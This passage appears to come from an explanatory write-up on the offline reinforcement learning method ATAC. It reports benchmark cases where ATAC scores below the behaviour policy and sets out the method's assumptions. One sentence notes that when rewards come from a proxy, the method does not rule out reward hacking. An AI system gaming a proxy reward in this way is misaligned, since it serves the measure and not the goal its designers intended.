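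The guarantee fails if the network cannot represent the behaviour policy. On eight datasets of robot-hand tasks, collected from people or from policies imitating them, ATAC scored below the behaviour policy even at the best β. On one pen-moving task, the behaviour policy scored 208 and ATAC scored 53. Cheng and colleagues suspect that their networks could not reproduce the human behaviour, and report that none of the competing methods beat the behaviour policy either. On the other 16 datasets, ATAC's final policy beat the behaviour policy 14 times and was slightly below it twice.

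ATAC also assumes that the recorded rewards are the true ones. If they come from a proxy, the method guarantees only that the proxy return does not fall, which does not rule out reward hacking. Its safety across all values of β depends on the critic always being able to choose the correct estimates. Max-Min lacks this safety because setting r too high removes the true reward from the uncertainty set.
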